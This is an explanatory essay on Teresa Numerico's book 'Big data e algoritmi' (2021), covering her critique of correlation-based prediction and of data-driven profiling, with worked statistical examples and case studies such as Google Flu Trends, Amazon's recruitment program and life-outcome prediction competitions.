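# Teresa Numerico's "Big data e algoritmi. Prospettive critiche" (2021): its arguments, sources and reception

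## What is the book, and what does it claim?

*Big data e algoritmi. Prospettive critiche* ("Big data and algorithms: critical perspectives", 2021) is a book in Italian by Teresa Numerico, a philosopher of science at Roma Tre University. It is about the use of large collections of digital records to interpret what people do, predict what they will do next and make decisions about them. Numerico holds that automated interpretation of social life cannot be objective or neutral, and that anyone subject to an automated decision should get an explanation of it.

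### The author

Numerico came to the subject through the history of computing. Her *Alan Turing e l'intelligenza delle macchine* (2005) is an intellectual biography of the English logician Alan Turing, one of the founders of computer science. When it appeared, she had a doctorate in the history of science and technology and a research post at London South Bank University. The chapters run from Turing's early work in logic, through his wartime codebreaking, to his design for an early computer and his experiments in training machines. Researchers in both artificial intelligence and cybernetics (the study of control and communication in animals and machines) claim Turing as a master, but Numerico presents him as fitting neither field. He considered machines that would organise themselves, learn from their errors and change their own programs in response to outside stimuli. Numerico (2016) returned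 to his methods for simulating intelligence in *Language and communication in Turing's machine intelligence*.

This background shows in her later criticism. In *Towards a Critique of Algorithmic Reason*, an article in the philosophy journal *Trópos*, Numerico (2021) points out that the abstract model of the computer began as part of a proof that no general method can determine whether any given program will ever stop. She adds that a computer can deal only with problems that someone has completely formalised, and that enthusiasm for artificial intelligence does not change this. She is right about this restriction, but it applies to the form of the input rather than its subject. Current systems can handle ordinary language and pictures because engineers first turn both into numbers.

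Numerico's interest in data grew out of the digital humanities, the use of computers to study texts and other cultural material. In *Dati Modelli Interpretazioni*, Numerico (2018) called it naive to think that the data scholars collect from texts are pure, because making them already involves interpretation, perhaps implicit. A 2019 essay in the journal *Consecutio rerum* extended the question beyond the humanities to artificial intelligence and the politics of datafication, which means turning behaviour and social relations into digital records that a machine can measure and process. In *La discriminazione inevitabile di un sistema ristretto di potere*, a March 2021 review of a popular book by the French modeller Aurélie Jean, Numerico (2021) identified "interpretation" as that book's central word. Her own book was already out by then or came out within weeks.

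### Publication and contents

The Roman publisher Carocci issued *Big data e algoritmi* in its series Studi Superiori ("higher studies"), at 292 pages and 26 euros. The book was out by 12 June 2021, when Francesco Antonelli (2021) reviewed it for the daily *il manifesto* in *Una radicale società della digitalizzazione*, giving its price and page count. One Italian bookshop dates it December 2021 but also lists 292 pages, so the later date probably reflects a reprint or a catalogue error rather than a revised edition.

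Numerico's *Trópos* article, in an issue dated May 2021, also cites the book, once by page range. But journal issue dates are weak evidence of when an article was finished. Her article for the second 2020 issue of the philosophy journal *Pólemos* bears a typesetter's stamp of 22 September 2021. The review is firmer evidence, and it shows that the book was in print by early June.

Three sources describe the book's contents. Carocci's summary states its thesis. Antonelli reports how Numerico defines her terms and identifies two central themes: how people construct their relation to reality, and how human beings, power and artificial intelligence affect one another. In the *Trópos* article, Numerico refers readers to the book on the danger of combining dirty or outdated data with rigid learning methods where citizens' rights are at stake. She also refers them to it on how prejudice enters predictions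 through assumptions that are taken to be neutral.

The *Trópos* and *Pólemos* articles give the reasoning in much more detail than the summary or the review, but they are separate works, and their arguments may not appear in the same form in the book.

### From a record to a prediction

According to Antonelli, Numerico uses "big data" to mean the enormous mass of information that comes from the "traces" of people's behaviour online. Social network posts and card payments both leave such traces. An algorithm is the set of fixed steps that a machine follows to process the information. Film recommendations, which Numerico uses as an example in *Pólemos*, show how the two work together.

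Suppose a viewer on a streaming service watches a thriller to the end and abandons a comedy after ten minutes. For each event, the service stores the account, the title, the time and the minutes watched. These records turn an evening at home into data. They are worth little by themselves, but the service has them for millions of accounts. In the *Pólemos* article *Tecnologia digitale, dati e algoritmi per riorganizzare gli schemi dell'esperienza cognitiva*, Numerico (2020) observes that data, which come in one at a time, acquire their value together in the database that connects them.

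An engineer could now write a rule by hand, for instance that anyone who finishes two thrillers should see an advertisement for a third. Machine learning works differently. The engineer supplies examples, and a program derives the rule from them. The examples are the training data. Here they might cover 10,000 viewers who finished films A and B and then started film C. If 7,200 of them also finished C, the estimate for the next viewer who has finished A and B is

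7,200 / 10,000 = 0.72,

or a 72% chance of finishing C. If the same calculation gives 41% for film D, the service shows C first. (The numbers are invented, and a real system combines a great many more quantities than two films.) The prediction takes what earlier viewers did and expects the same of a new viewer who resembles them.

The program can rank the films using only a correlation, meaning that some things tend to occur together. The calculation does not include the reason, which might be that A, B and C share a director or that the service promoted all three on the same weekend.

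The number also depends on a decision viewers don't see: someone at the company chose to treat finishing a film as a sign of liking it. A viewer who fell asleep during the film is therefore counted as having liked it. Minutes watched are a proxy, a measurable quantity used in place of one that nobody can measure directly.

The definition of an algorithm as a set of fixed steps describes how the program derives its rule, but the rule itself comes from the examples. In a large system, no engineer has written that rule down or could easily work it out by inspecting the system. Much of the later argument about opacity depends on this.

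Numerico says that a bad film recommendation does little harm, though she suspects that constant suggestions also shape taste. Such a system can do well even if its guesses are wrong. She worries more when institutions use the same kind of inference in areas where a wrong guess does more harm, such as predictive policing, face recognition, welfare decisions or estimates of whether a convicted person will reoffend. In the *Trópos* article she adds credit scores, insurance premiums, job shortlists and university admission.

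### The belief that data can replace theory

Antonelli describes the outlook that Numerico opposes in the book. Since people now leave records of nearly every part of their lives, its adherents see no need to ask why people act as they do, which was the main concern of traditional science. They think it is enough to find relations between things, predict behaviour from them and act on the prediction. This approach was first used in marketing and business strategy and has since spread to public policy.

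Chris Anderson, then editor of the American technology magazine *Wired*, gave this outlook its sharpest form in his 2008 article "The End of Theory", which Numerico cites in her own articles. He declared in the subtitle that the "data deluge" had made the scientific method obsolete. In Numerico's summary, he claims there is now so much data that correlation can replace explanation. She credits his article with starting the whole literature in favour of computational readings of big data in the social sciences. Research that looks for correlations without starting from a theory that would explain them is called data-driven science.

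Others made the case more carefully than Anderson. In *Big Data* (2013), Viktor Mayer-Schönberger and Kenneth Cukier argued that for many practical purposes it is enough to know what is happening without knowing why. They did not announce the end of theory, and they also discussed the dangers. The subtitle of the Italian edition describes a revolution that "already threatens our freedom". Numerico cites the book when she accepts that large digital collections may open new possibilities for analysis. She also mentions Alex Pentland, whose *Social Physics* (2014) defends the use of correlations in the study of society, and Michael Nielsen, who proposed in *Reinventing Discovery* (2012) that the idea of explanation should change so that the limits of the human mind no longer constrain it. Nielsen's proposal is harder to answer than Anderson's because it keeps explanation and drops only the expectation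 that people can hold all of it in their heads.

Numerico finds two assumptions behind the optimism. The first is that errors in a collection of data become harmless if the collection is large enough. The second is that algorithms can find meaningful patterns, and put people into the right groups, more efficiently than humans can. In the *Trópos* article she replies that nobody has demonstrated either assumption. That would be too strong as a general claim about patterns, since programs had beaten the best human players at chess and Go well before 2021. Her argument in *Pólemos* is narrower and more defensible. Nobody knows all the variables at work in real social life, so nobody can guarantee that groups built from past frequencies will give reliable forecasts.

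Numerico traces the outlook back well before 2008. In *Libraries of the Future* (1965), the American psychologist J. C. R. Licklider, who had run the computing office of the US defence research agency ARPA, imagined a machine that would work on the entire "fund of knowledge" at once. It would join the library to the laboratory, so that new experimental results could be connected to everything already known without a scientist having to read it all. Numerico takes this as the missing link between cybernetics and data-driven science. She argues that later enthusiasts inherited the idea that searching all the data by brute force is better than having a person select the part that matters. She also stresses the word "hopefully" in Licklider's remark that human beings will still have insights, and reads it as a sign of doubt.

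The passages she quotes also allow a milder reading. Licklider wrote that people would do better by "controlling and monitoring the processing of information" than by handling every detail themselves. He was describing a division of labour with a person in charge, which is a much weaker claim than Anderson's that theory is no longer needed. They share the ambition to use everything at once.

### The thesis in three steps

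Numerico begins from the claim that people make data rather than simply find it. The word suggests the opposite, because the Italian *dato*, like the English "data", comes from the Latin for "given", and Numerico quotes a dictionary that defines it as what is immediately present to knowledge before any elaboration. She holds that there is no raw data, because someone has always chosen what to record, with which instrument and for what purpose, as the streaming company did when it used minutes watched as a measure of enjoyment. Carocci's summary of the book applies the point to the technology as a whole. Human beings invented and developed it, so it retains their genius, instability and prejudices, and often their arrogance. In the articles she develops this by drawing on Edmund Husserl, the founder of phenomenology, who warned against using a formal method after losing sight of what gave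 it meaning.

Numerico then turns to power. Sorting people by means of data does something to them beyond describing them. According to the summary, the difficulty arises in uncertain, real-life settings where the goal can't be defined in a single way. In hiring, for example, a good employee may be one who stays for years, sells a lot, or is liked by colleagues. Each definition produces a different shortlist, so somebody has to choose one. Numerico argues that if an algorithm then produces the list, the person who set the criteria can hide behind an opaque device and avoid responsibility for the outcome, even an unjust one. A rejected applicant has no one with whom to dispute the result.

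The argument ends with a demand that public bodies and private firms that use automated decisions give the people concerned explicit and shared explanations. The summary ends with the point that algorithmic assessments must not become the alibi for a new *latinorum* of the international "techno-aristocracy". Italian readers know the word from Alessandro Manzoni's novel *I promessi sposi*, in which a frightened priest puts off a young man's wedding with a string of Latin terms. The young man, who knows no Latin, asks what he is supposed to do with this *latinorum*. The priest is hiding the fact that a local nobleman has threatened him. The word therefore implies both that technical language is hard to understand and that it can conceal whose interest a decision serves.

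A reader can accept one of these claims without accepting the next. A statistician may agree that people make data but still think that a long record of accurate predictions justifies using the data. A judge may agree that scoring defendants is an exercise of power but care more about a right of appeal than an explanation of how the score was produced. Numerico therefore has to show why accuracy is not enough and why the remedy should be to give reasons.

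## Can correlations in data replace explanation?

Numerico argues that correlations cannot replace explanation, at least where the data is about people. This argument builds on her claim that people make data rather than find it.

### What goes into a record

In *Pólemos*, Numerico adds that data have to fit together with other data, and that the way people collect and store them limits how they can be used later. She draws on Sabina Leonelli, a philosopher of science who spent fifteen years studying how researchers handle data. In *La ricerca scientifica nell'era dei Big Data* (2018), Leonelli gives the example of a person's height, weight and family situation. A doctor can use them for a diagnosis, an epidemiologist to study public health, and a supermarket chain to work out what a customer likes to buy. Analysts also need to know where data came from and how they were generated, because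 otherwise they can't judge which interpretations are plausible.

Numerico also cites a collection edited by the media historian Lisa Gitelman, *"Raw Data" Is an Oxymoron* (2013), whose title sums up the view. In *Big data, bigger dilemmas*, Ekbia, Mattioli and colleagues (2015) describe a practical example, a program called Emotive that British researchers built to rate 2,000 tweets a second for eight emotions. The researchers hoped to map the national mood and give early warning of unrest. Grief was not one of the eight emotions, and the program put football fans' happiness after a win in the same category as royalists' happiness after a royal birth.

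Data that depend on human choices can still be accurate. A thermometer reading depends on an instrument and a scale that somebody chose, and it is still a good guide to the temperature. But a program could predict every one of Emotive's labels and still be a poor guide to how people feel, because the labels themselves may not match people's feelings.

### Phenomena and appearances

Numerico describes this gap with a distinction that Ekbia and colleagues take from the philosopher Bas van Fraassen. A phenomenon is an observable object, event or process, and an appearance is what a measurement of it yields. Mercury orbits the Sun in one direction, but to an observer on Earth it sometimes seems to go backwards. An astronomer could predict these reversals from a table of earlier ones, but a theory of the solar system goes further and derives them from the motions of the two planets. Van Fraassen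 gives the name "Appearance-from-Reality" criterion to the demand that a theory show how reality produces the measurements.

According to Ekbia and colleagues, radical supporters of big data drop this demand and treat the appearance as if it were the phenomenon. The streaming service's film rankings fit this description. Numerico concludes that data-driven science reverses the aim of modern science, which was to get behind appearances. (Her Italian translation in *Pólemos* turns the phrase "letting go of mechanical explanations" into making do with them, the opposite of what Ekbia and colleagues wrote. The *Trópos* article quotes the English.)

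Her use of van Fraassen is less secure. In *Trópos* she cites him for the view that this was the true objective of modern science. But van Fraassen is an empiricist who thinks a theory need only be right about what can be observed. Ekbia and colleagues report that he shows physicists already abandoned the criterion in quantum mechanics. They add that such complaints have a long history. Followers of Descartes objected to Newton's gravity because it acts at a distance, but Newton's physics survived. Giving up one kind of explanation is therefore not a sign of bad science in itself, so Numerico needs a further reason to distrust correlations.

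### The assumption that the past will repeat itself

She finds one in induction, which means inferring from past cases what will hold in new ones. At the end of the *Trópos* article, Numerico names two assumptions behind machine learning: that what happened before will happen again, and that people who are alike in some respects will behave alike. She refers readers there to specific pages of *Big data e algoritmi*, so the book evidently deals with both.

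Numerico argues that induction works only where events are fairly regular, and she calls this a strongly conservative assumption to make about society. In *Trópos* she cites Norbert Wiener, the founder of cybernetics, who wrote that good social statistics need "long runs under essentially constant conditions" and doubted that society offers them. Her point is narrower than the problem philosophers have known since David Hume, that no number of past cases proves anything about the next one. Doctors and bakers rely on induction too, so that problem gives no reason to single out algorithms.

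Calude and Longo (2016), in *The Deluge of Spurious Correlations in Big Data*, give a mathematical reason for similar doubts. Many systems that follow fixed laws will eventually return close to almost any earlier state, but the average wait is one divided by the probability of that state. Suppose one urn holds 100 numbered balls and another is empty. Every second, someone draws a number at random and moves that ball to the other urn. The expected wait until all the balls are back in the first urn is about 2^100 seconds, some three trillion times the age of the universe. So when a system has many variables, its present state has probably never occurred before. Calude and Longo quote physicists who, using the example of weather forecasting, concluded that predictions "based solely on observational data soon become problematic". However, a forecast can be useful without an exact repeat, as the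 streaming service does well enough with viewers who are roughly alike.

Numerico also argues that a probabilistic verdict can never be false. If a system gives a job applicant an 80% chance of being unsuitable, neither a suitable nor an unsuitable applicant would contradict it. This is true of one applicant, but over many applicants the figure can be checked, since about 80 in every 100 should turn out to be unsuitable. An employer can't make that check if it rejects all of them.

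### Regularities that come from size alone

Numerico disputes the belief that errors stop mattering in a large enough collection, citing another part of Calude and Longo's paper. Their argument starts with rows of 0s and 1s. The row 01100110 has no three equal digits at equal intervals, but adding a ninth digit always creates such a triple. A 0 completes one at positions 1, 5 and 9, and a 1 completes one at positions 3, 6 and 9. All 512 possible rows of nine digits contain at least one such triple.

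A theorem by the Dutch mathematician Bartel van der Waerden generalises this. For any number of symbols and any length of pattern, there is a row length beyond which the pattern must occur. Any database can be written as a row of symbols, so every large enough database contains such regularities, whatever it is about. Frank Ramsey proved a similar theorem about relations. For example, any group of six people, whoever they are, includes three who all know each other or three who are all strangers to each other.

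Calude and Longo then conclude that the overwhelming majority of correlations are spurious. They call a correlation spurious if it appears in a randomly generated database. Data are random, roughly, if no program can produce them from a shorter description. Nearly all long rows of digits are random in this sense. Of the rows with 2,048 digits, fewer than one in 10^82 can be shortened by 13.6%.

The regularities are proven to exist, but this conclusion goes further than the proof. It gives every possible database equal weight, whereas real ones come from shops, hospitals and telephones, and usually compress well because they have structure. The guaranteed patterns are also slight. A row needs 35 digits to guarantee four equal digits at equal intervals, and 1,132 to guarantee six. A bound that Elwyn Berlekamp published in 1968 shows that even a row of 15 billion digits need not contain thirty.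 The theorems refute the idea that a regularity means something just because it is there, but they don't show what share of the correlations in a shop's records is worthless. Calude and Longo say that their results do not "destroy" data science, and they accept that it has had many successes.

### Searching through a thousand variables

Chance correlations are a different problem, and a more familiar one in everyday statistics. Suppose an analyst has 1,000 variables with no connection between them and tests every pair for a correlation. The number of pairs is

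1,000 × 999 / 2 = 499,500.

With a 1% significance threshold, an unrelated pair of variables passes the test by chance one time in a hundred. An analyst who tests every pair among 1,000 unrelated variables should therefore expect about 5,000 false discoveries. With 2,000 variables there are 1,999,000 pairs and about 20,000 false discoveries, so doubling the number of variables roughly quadruples the errors.

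Statisticians have several remedies. The analyst can set some records aside and retest the 5,000 discoveries on them. About 50 will pass by luck, and retesting those on a third set of records will probably leave one or none. The analyst can also divide the threshold by the number of tests. Each pair then has to meet a threshold of about 2 in 100 million, which keeps the chance of any false discovery in the whole search to 1% at most.

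Having more records of each variable also helps. With 100 records, a correlation has to reach about 0.26, on a scale where 1 is perfect, to pass the 1% test. With 10,000 records, it only has to reach 0.026. About 5,000 unrelated pairs will still pass, but their correlations will be so weak that an analyst looking for strong ones can ignore them. Numerico writes that spurious correlations increase with the amount of data, but she does not distinguish between adding variables, which produces more spurious correlations, and adding records of the same variables, which makes the spurious ones easier to recognise.

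These remedies address only correlations that arise by chance. The records kept aside for testing cover the same period as the rest of the data and were collected with the same instruments, so they can contain the same errors. For example, a viewer who fell asleep during the film counts as satisfied in either set.

The remedies also don't show what causes what. Calude and Longo recall a 2010 study in which the economists Carmen Reinhart and Kenneth Rogoff reported slower growth in countries whose public debt was above 90% of GDP. American politicians used the figure in budget debates. Critics replied that slow growth might be causing the debt, and the result later failed to replicate. A government deciding whether to cut spending needs to know which way the effect runs, even if someone who only wants to forecast growth may not.

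### Google Flu Trends

The best-known failure of this kind of prediction was a Google service, launched in 2008, that estimated flu levels in the United States from people's searches. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) published the official figure, the share of doctor visits for flu-like illness, about two weeks late. Google's developers compared 50 million search terms with 1,152 official data points and chose 45. Some terms, such as those about high school basketball, followed the flu figures only because both peak in winter, and the developers removed these by hand. When they tested the system on data from 2007–08 that they had kept aside, its estimates had an average correlation of 0.97 with the official figures.

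Google revised the system after it missed the 2009 swine flu pandemic, which came outside the usual season. Between 21 August 2011 and 1 September 2013, its estimates were too high in 100 of 108 weeks. In the winter of 2012–13, it estimated more than double the official share of visits. Its average error was 0.486, compared with 0.311 for a model that projected from CDC figures already three weeks old, and 0.232 for a model that combined Google's estimates with those figures.

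Google had probably caused much of the trouble. In June 2011 it began suggesting additional search terms to users, and by February 2012 it was showing possible diagnoses to people who searched for symptoms such as a cough. Flu-related searches could then rise even when flu cases did not. The developers had no theory of why people search for what they do, so the system could not adjust for the change. This supports Numerico's point about stable conditions. But the model that combined searches with doctors' reports had the smallest error, so the searches did add useful information. Google stopped publishing the estimates in 2015.

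### Husserl on losing the meaning of a method

Husserl's last major work, *The Crisis of European Sciences*, is central to both articles. Husserl begins with people who measure fields and build walls, and who learn to make edges straighter. Geometers replace these edges with perfectly straight lines, which exist only in thought but allow exact proofs. Galileo then treats nature itself as if it consisted of such shapes and quantities, so that even warmth and colour count only through something measurable. Algebra replaces the shapes with symbols, so people can calculate by rule. A student can work out a speed by differentiating a formula for distance without thinking of anything that moves.

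Husserl called this last stage technicisation. He considered it legitimate and even necessary, provided that scientists practise it in a "fully conscious way" and remember what first connected the method to the world. He complained that they had stopped doing so.

Numerico extends Husserl's argument from physics to data about people. She says that data scientists treat social life as completely measurable and overlook the interpretation that any measurement of it requires, and that they then leave the task of connecting the data to an algorithm whose workings they don't examine. In a footnote in *Pólemos*, she adds that nothing prevents the use of Husserl's argument in the social sciences. She says the risk is clearer when the object of study is more uncertain.

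Husserl's advice to go back to the origin of a method applies well to proxies. An engineer at the streaming service may inherit a column headed "liked" without knowing that a colleague filled it with the films people finished. Finding out how the column was filled would correct the mistaken assumption that people liked all of those films.

Husserl's argument applies less well to the rule that a program derives from examples. A student can recover the reasoning behind a rule of algebra because someone once understood it, but no engineer wrote the program's rule, so there is no such reasoning to recover. Numerico writes that Husserl seems to have foreseen the difficulty of checking intelligent algorithms, but the problem he described was forgetting reasoning that people once understood. He also never suggested that technicised physics made bad predictions. His argument is about understanding,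 so it cannot show that forecasts from correlations will fail.

### Memory and perception handed over to machines

The *Trópos* article uses Hannah Arendt's discussion of the telescope in *The Human Condition* (1958) to explain the handover itself. Galileo's telescope extended the eye, but people still used their own reason to judge what they saw. Numerico argues that algorithms take over the judging as well. She draws on the French philosopher Bernard Stiegler's idea that human beings have always kept part of their memory in tools, and that every such tool comes with its own policy about what to keep. In data science, sensors and definitions of variables replace memory, and calculation replaces reason.

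Numerico traces this back to cybernetics. Ross Ashby, one of its pioneers, regarded memory as a metaphor needed only by an observer who cannot see everything about the present. Tenuti's *Introduzione* (2021) to the same issue of *Trópos* explains that on this view perception too is only a name for how limited observers access reality, and that anyone who could store and process all the data would need neither memory nor perception.

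Numerico concludes that such systems leave no room for doubt or for detecting errors. That goes too far, since researchers did detect the errors of Google Flu Trends, but only because doctors were still reporting cases. If the CDC had relied on the searches instead to save money, nobody would have had a figure to compare them with.

### Hurricanes

Weather forecasters now have something close to what Anderson promised. Conventional models use supercomputers to solve the equations that govern the atmosphere, while the new AI models learn patterns from past weather. The US National Hurricane Center began using AI models in June 2025. That October, Fortune (2025) reported that Google's model had done best on forecasts up to 72 hours ahead in its first real-time test, Hurricane Erin, although forecasts three to five days ahead matter most for evacuations.

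Later results are hard to dismiss. In August 2026 *Nature* published *Operational Tropical Cyclone Forecasting with AI* (2026). Google DeepMind (2026) summarised the main finding as being that its model's three-day forecasts are, on average, as good as the two-day forecasts of earlier models. When Hurricane Isaias formed that October, conventional models first forecast a track towards south-eastern Louisiana. Google DeepMind's model forecast one towards the western Florida Panhandle, where the storm came ashore near Destin (Meszaros, 2026, *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts*).

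The physicists whom Calude and Longo cite named this field as a problem for prediction from observations alone. But the AI models learn from more than observations. In eNCA's *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots* (2026), Dan Brown, who heads the center's operations, points out that physics-based models built the baseline for their training. Google DeepMind described two kinds of training data when it presented its cyclone model in June 2025. One is a reconstruction of past weather over the whole Earth. Weather services make such reconstructions by combining old observations with a physical model, whose equations fill in places where nobody took a measurement. The other is a database of nearly 5,000 observed cyclones, which depends much less on the equations because specialists compile it from satellite images, aircraft measurements and similar evidence.

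Theory therefore helped to make the data, which counts against Anderson and agrees with Leonelli. The case gives Numerico less support, because the AI model learned from the data without solving the equations and still forecasts better than the programs that do solve them. It does not explain why a storm takes a particular track, which still takes physics. Forecasters also have to choose between models, because a single one can "wildly flip" its projection from one run to the next, as Brown told eNCA's readers. Still, people can rely on these forecasts when deciding whether to leave their homes.

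Citing the physicist Alessandro Vespignani, Numerico had already written that a hurricane is not affected if someone overestimates its strength, whereas people are influenced by the image others form of them. This distinction restricts her thesis to social prediction. Her points about induction and spurious correlations are not restricted in this way, but the hurricane forecasts show that these points are not enough by themselves to discredit a prediction.

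The distinction between nature and society also doesn't quite separate the cases where correlations predict well from those where they fail. Flu is a natural process, but Google's estimates of it went wrong because people's searches changed. Electricity companies forecast how much power millions of people will use tomorrow, accurately enough to run the grid. The conditions behind these forecasts change slowly, and the companies learn within a day how wrong they were.

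## How does sorting people by data become power over them?

Numerico's argument about power concerns forecasts that single out individuals, unlike a forecast of tomorrow's electricity demand. An institution sorts people into groups, uses a group's record to predict what one member will do, and acts on the prediction. For example, if a company receives a forecast that a woman will not pay her phone bill, it can refuse her a contract.

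Numerico returned to this process in a 2025 article for a round table that Giovanni Semi (2025) introduced in *Presentazione*. This article and the *Pólemos* article show how many choices people make before a program produces a result.

### Categories and labels

Numerico starts from *Sorting Things Out* (1999), Geoffrey Bowker and Susan Leigh Star's study of classification. They write that every category "valorizes some point of view and silences another". They call classification an ethical choice, and therefore dangerous, though not bad in itself. They don't want to abolish categories, since nobody can do without them.

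Numerico adds an example from Deborah Stone's *Counting* (2020). The founders of the United States settled a conflict between North and South by counting each enslaved person as three-fifths of a person in the federal census. Even if officials did the sums correctly, the total reflected a political bargain.

Developers make similar choices when they prepare training data. The legal scholar Mireille Hildebrandt, whom Numerico quotes, points out that the features they use to label the examples determine which correlations a program can find. If a bank records late payments but not the reasons, its program can't distinguish a borrower who was in hospital from one who was careless. Hildebrandt stresses that this need not involve prejudice. The developer may not have thought of recording the reason.

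### A stand-in for the goal

Somebody also has to choose the program's aim, which engineers express as an objective function, a quantity that the system has to maximise or minimise. A company that wants good employees needs a proxy for "good", such as sales, years of service or resemblance to the people it already employs.

In the 2010s Amazon tried the last of these. According to Numerico's 2025 article, it trained a recruitment program on the CVs of its existing staff, who were mostly men. The program then selected mostly men, and Amazon abandoned it. Laura Sartori, a sociologist who replied to Numerico in the round table, describes the training data slightly differently, as past applications that Amazon had sorted into hired and rejected.

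On either account, the program reproduced Amazon's past hiring preferences, and a more accurate version would have reproduced them more faithfully. This is Numerico's best answer to a statistician who thinks that a record of correct predictions is enough, because a program can correctly predict whom Amazon would have hired without identifying who would do the job well.

The case also shows that people can discover a bias even if nobody understands the program's rule, because anyone can count the men and women on a shortlist.

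### Similarity and neighbourhood

Profiling assigns a person to a group by recorded traits to predict what that person will do, which requires deciding who resembles whom. Numerico takes her criticism of this step from the media scholar Wendy Hui Kyong Chun, who writes about homophily, the assumption built into network analysis that similar people group together and behave alike. Marketing firms rely on this assumption when they use what people's neighbours buy to guess what those people will buy.

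Numerico objects that the method keeps what members of a group have in common and plays down their differences. She regards judging people by their group, regardless of what they have done, as the basis of all discrimination.

Her main example is the "heat list" that the Chicago police used to identify the people most likely to commit a murder or be murdered. Chun argues that the police did not need to enter anyone's race, because a system based on neighbourhoods was enough to discriminate by race.

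Some invented numbers show how this can happen. Suppose a city has two districts of 10,000 people each. Black residents make up 90% of the first and 10% of the second, and everyone else is white. A program with no information about race lists 5% of each group in the first district and 1% of each group in the second. It therefore lists 460 of the city's 10,000 Black residents (450 + 10) and 140 of its 10,000 white residents (50 + 90). A Black resident is more than three times as likely as a white resident to be on the list.

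Numerico gives no figures for the real list, so her example doesn't show how large the effect was in Chicago. A disparity also doesn't prove that a forecast is wrong, since the danger of being shot may differ between districts. But the list mixes likely killers with likely victims, so a person's score doesn't settle whether the police should offer them protection or put them under surveillance.

### From the group to one person

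Numerico said in 2025 that statistics allow forecasts about a series of cases but not a verdict on any single case within it. She argues that institutions ignore this limit when they use a statistical result to refuse someone a mortgage or a welfare payment.

A hypothetical benefits office has 10,000 claimants, 2% of whom are committing fraud. It buys a program that correctly classifies 90% of the fraudulent claimants and 90% of the honest ones.

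| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraudulent | 180 | 20 | 200 |
| Honest | 980 | 8,820 | 9,800 |
| Total | 1,160 | 8,840 | 10,000 |

Of the 1,160 people the program flags, only 180 (15.5%) are fraudulent and the other 980 are honest. Honest claimants greatly outnumber fraudulent ones, so even a small error rate among them produces many false flags.

If the office stops payments to everyone on the list, it punishes more than five honest people for each fraud it catches. The same statistics make the program useful if the office checks their files first, because it would find 180 frauds among the 1,160 people listed, compared with about 23 among 1,160 claimants chosen at random.

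Numerico goes too far if she means that we can learn nothing about an individual from group figures. A rate of 15.5% is a good reason to check a flagged claimant's file before someone else's, though it is far from enough to call that claimant a cheat. The rate also depends on the choice of group. The same claimant might belong to a group with a much lower rate, such as people whose employers have just confirmed their income, and the program's output can't determine which group ought to count.

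### A detective who never checks

The 2025 article adds that these verdicts rest mainly on abduction, which means inferring a hypothesis that would explain the observed facts, as detectives do. Numerico extends the term to predictive policing and to COMPAS, an American program that estimates whether an offender will commit another crime. She says the hypotheses these systems produce have not gone through any shared method of validation.

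The comparison works well for the benefits office. If a claimant has changed address twice and missed an appointment, fraud would explain this, but so would an eviction. A detective would look for evidence to decide between the two, whereas an office that stops the payments straight away treats fraud as a finding when it is only a hypothesis. The comparison works less well for reoffending, because a crime that has not happened yet leaves no facts to explain.

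Numerico also says that nobody can assess how reliable such instruments are, but this is too strong. Researchers at Florida State University published a validation study of COMPAS in 2010, and anyone with the records can compare scores with later arrests. However, such a comparison tests the scores over many offenders, so a judge can't use it to determine whether the score is right about the defendant in court.

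### Insurers, doctors and human judgement

Defenders of these systems can reply that insurers and doctors act on group risk all the time. A young driver pays more because young drivers have more accidents, and a doctor prescribes a drug because it helped most patients in a trial.

An insurer, however, only needs to predict whether premiums will cover the whole group's claims, which is the kind of forecast Numerico accepts. It can be wrong about any particular driver, though a careful young driver may still find the price unfair. A doctor does treat one person, but normally examines the patient, orders further tests and changes the treatment if it fails, and the patient can refuse it. A benefits office that stops payments automatically offers none of these safeguards.

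Human officials make mistakes too. Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues (2024) note in *The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks* that institutions act on forecasts by both human experts and algorithms, and that forecasts about people's lives can be surprisingly inaccurate. If caseworkers wrongly accused 2,000 honest claimants where the program accuses 980, replacing the program with caseworkers would not be an improvement.

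Numerico's claim holds up only as a rule about action. A group's record can justify an inquiry into one of its members, but a penalty requires evidence about that person. How much this rule matters in practice depends on how well anyone can predict individual lives.

### Tests on real lives

The best-known test is the Fragile Families Challenge, whose results Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues reported in *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration* (2020). The organisers gave 160 teams data on American children and their families, collected from birth to age nine. The teams had to predict six outcomes at age fifteen, and the organisers scored them on families whose outcomes they had held back. The best entries were only slightly better than a simple model that used four variables chosen by an expert. Alex Pentland, whose defence of correlations in the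 social sciences Numerico cites, was a co-author.

Accuracy figures can be misleading in such tests. Only 6% of the families in the training data had been through an eviction, according to *The InterModel Vigorish (IMV) as a flexible and portable approach*. A program that predicted "no eviction" for everyone would be correct about 94% of the time but useless to a housing office.

Cantrell, Anchuri and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Learning Models Trained on a Longitudinal Survey Dataset Poorly Predict Hundreds*, extended the test to 484 outcomes in the same group of children, training up to 15,160 models for each outcome. They measured accuracy with R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than giving everyone the average. The median R² was 0.03, and for 31% of the outcomes the chosen model predicted no better than the average would. Some outcomes, such as height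 (0.62) and household income (0.53), were much easier to predict. But a model with a single variable usually did almost as well as the complex one.

These results don't transfer directly to a benefits office. Agencies often have records on more people and look only weeks or months ahead, not six years as in this study. But Cantrell and colleagues had far more information about each family and didn't have to account for changes from one generation to the next.

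*Births are difficult to predict even with rich survey and full-population register* (Sivak, Cantrell and colleagues, 2026) describes a Dutch competition in which 147 researchers tried to predict who would have a child between 2021 and 2023. Some used national government registers covering about 6 million people. Of the people the best register-based model predicted would have a child, 55% did. For the best model based on a survey of only 1,382 people, the figure was 91%, but that model missed a third of the people who had a child.

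A formula that used only people's survey answers about whether they wanted children did better than most of the models in the survey part of the competition. This supports Numerico more directly than her own argument about series and single cases does. The state's records of millions of lives were less informative than asking the people concerned. But the 91% also counts against her, because it shows that a prediction about an individual can be quite reliable.

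Newer methods may do better. Liu, Xi and colleagues (2026), in *LifeSentence*, retrained a language model on the life histories of about 65,000 people in Germany. The model correctly predicted the next event in a person's life 61.6% of the time, compared with 58.2% for the best older method. It got both the event and the person's age right in 35.3% of cases, compared with 15.0% for the older method. The task was easier in one respect, because the model was given that another event would happen. In the Dutch competition, by contrast, a language model did slightly worse than a conventional program.

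The German model also reproduced the gap between men's and women's pay and the loss of income that follows motherhood, without explicit information about either. For a sociologist, this is a sign that the model works. But if a lender used it to decide how much a young woman could borrow, she would be offered less because of a disadvantage she might never suffer.

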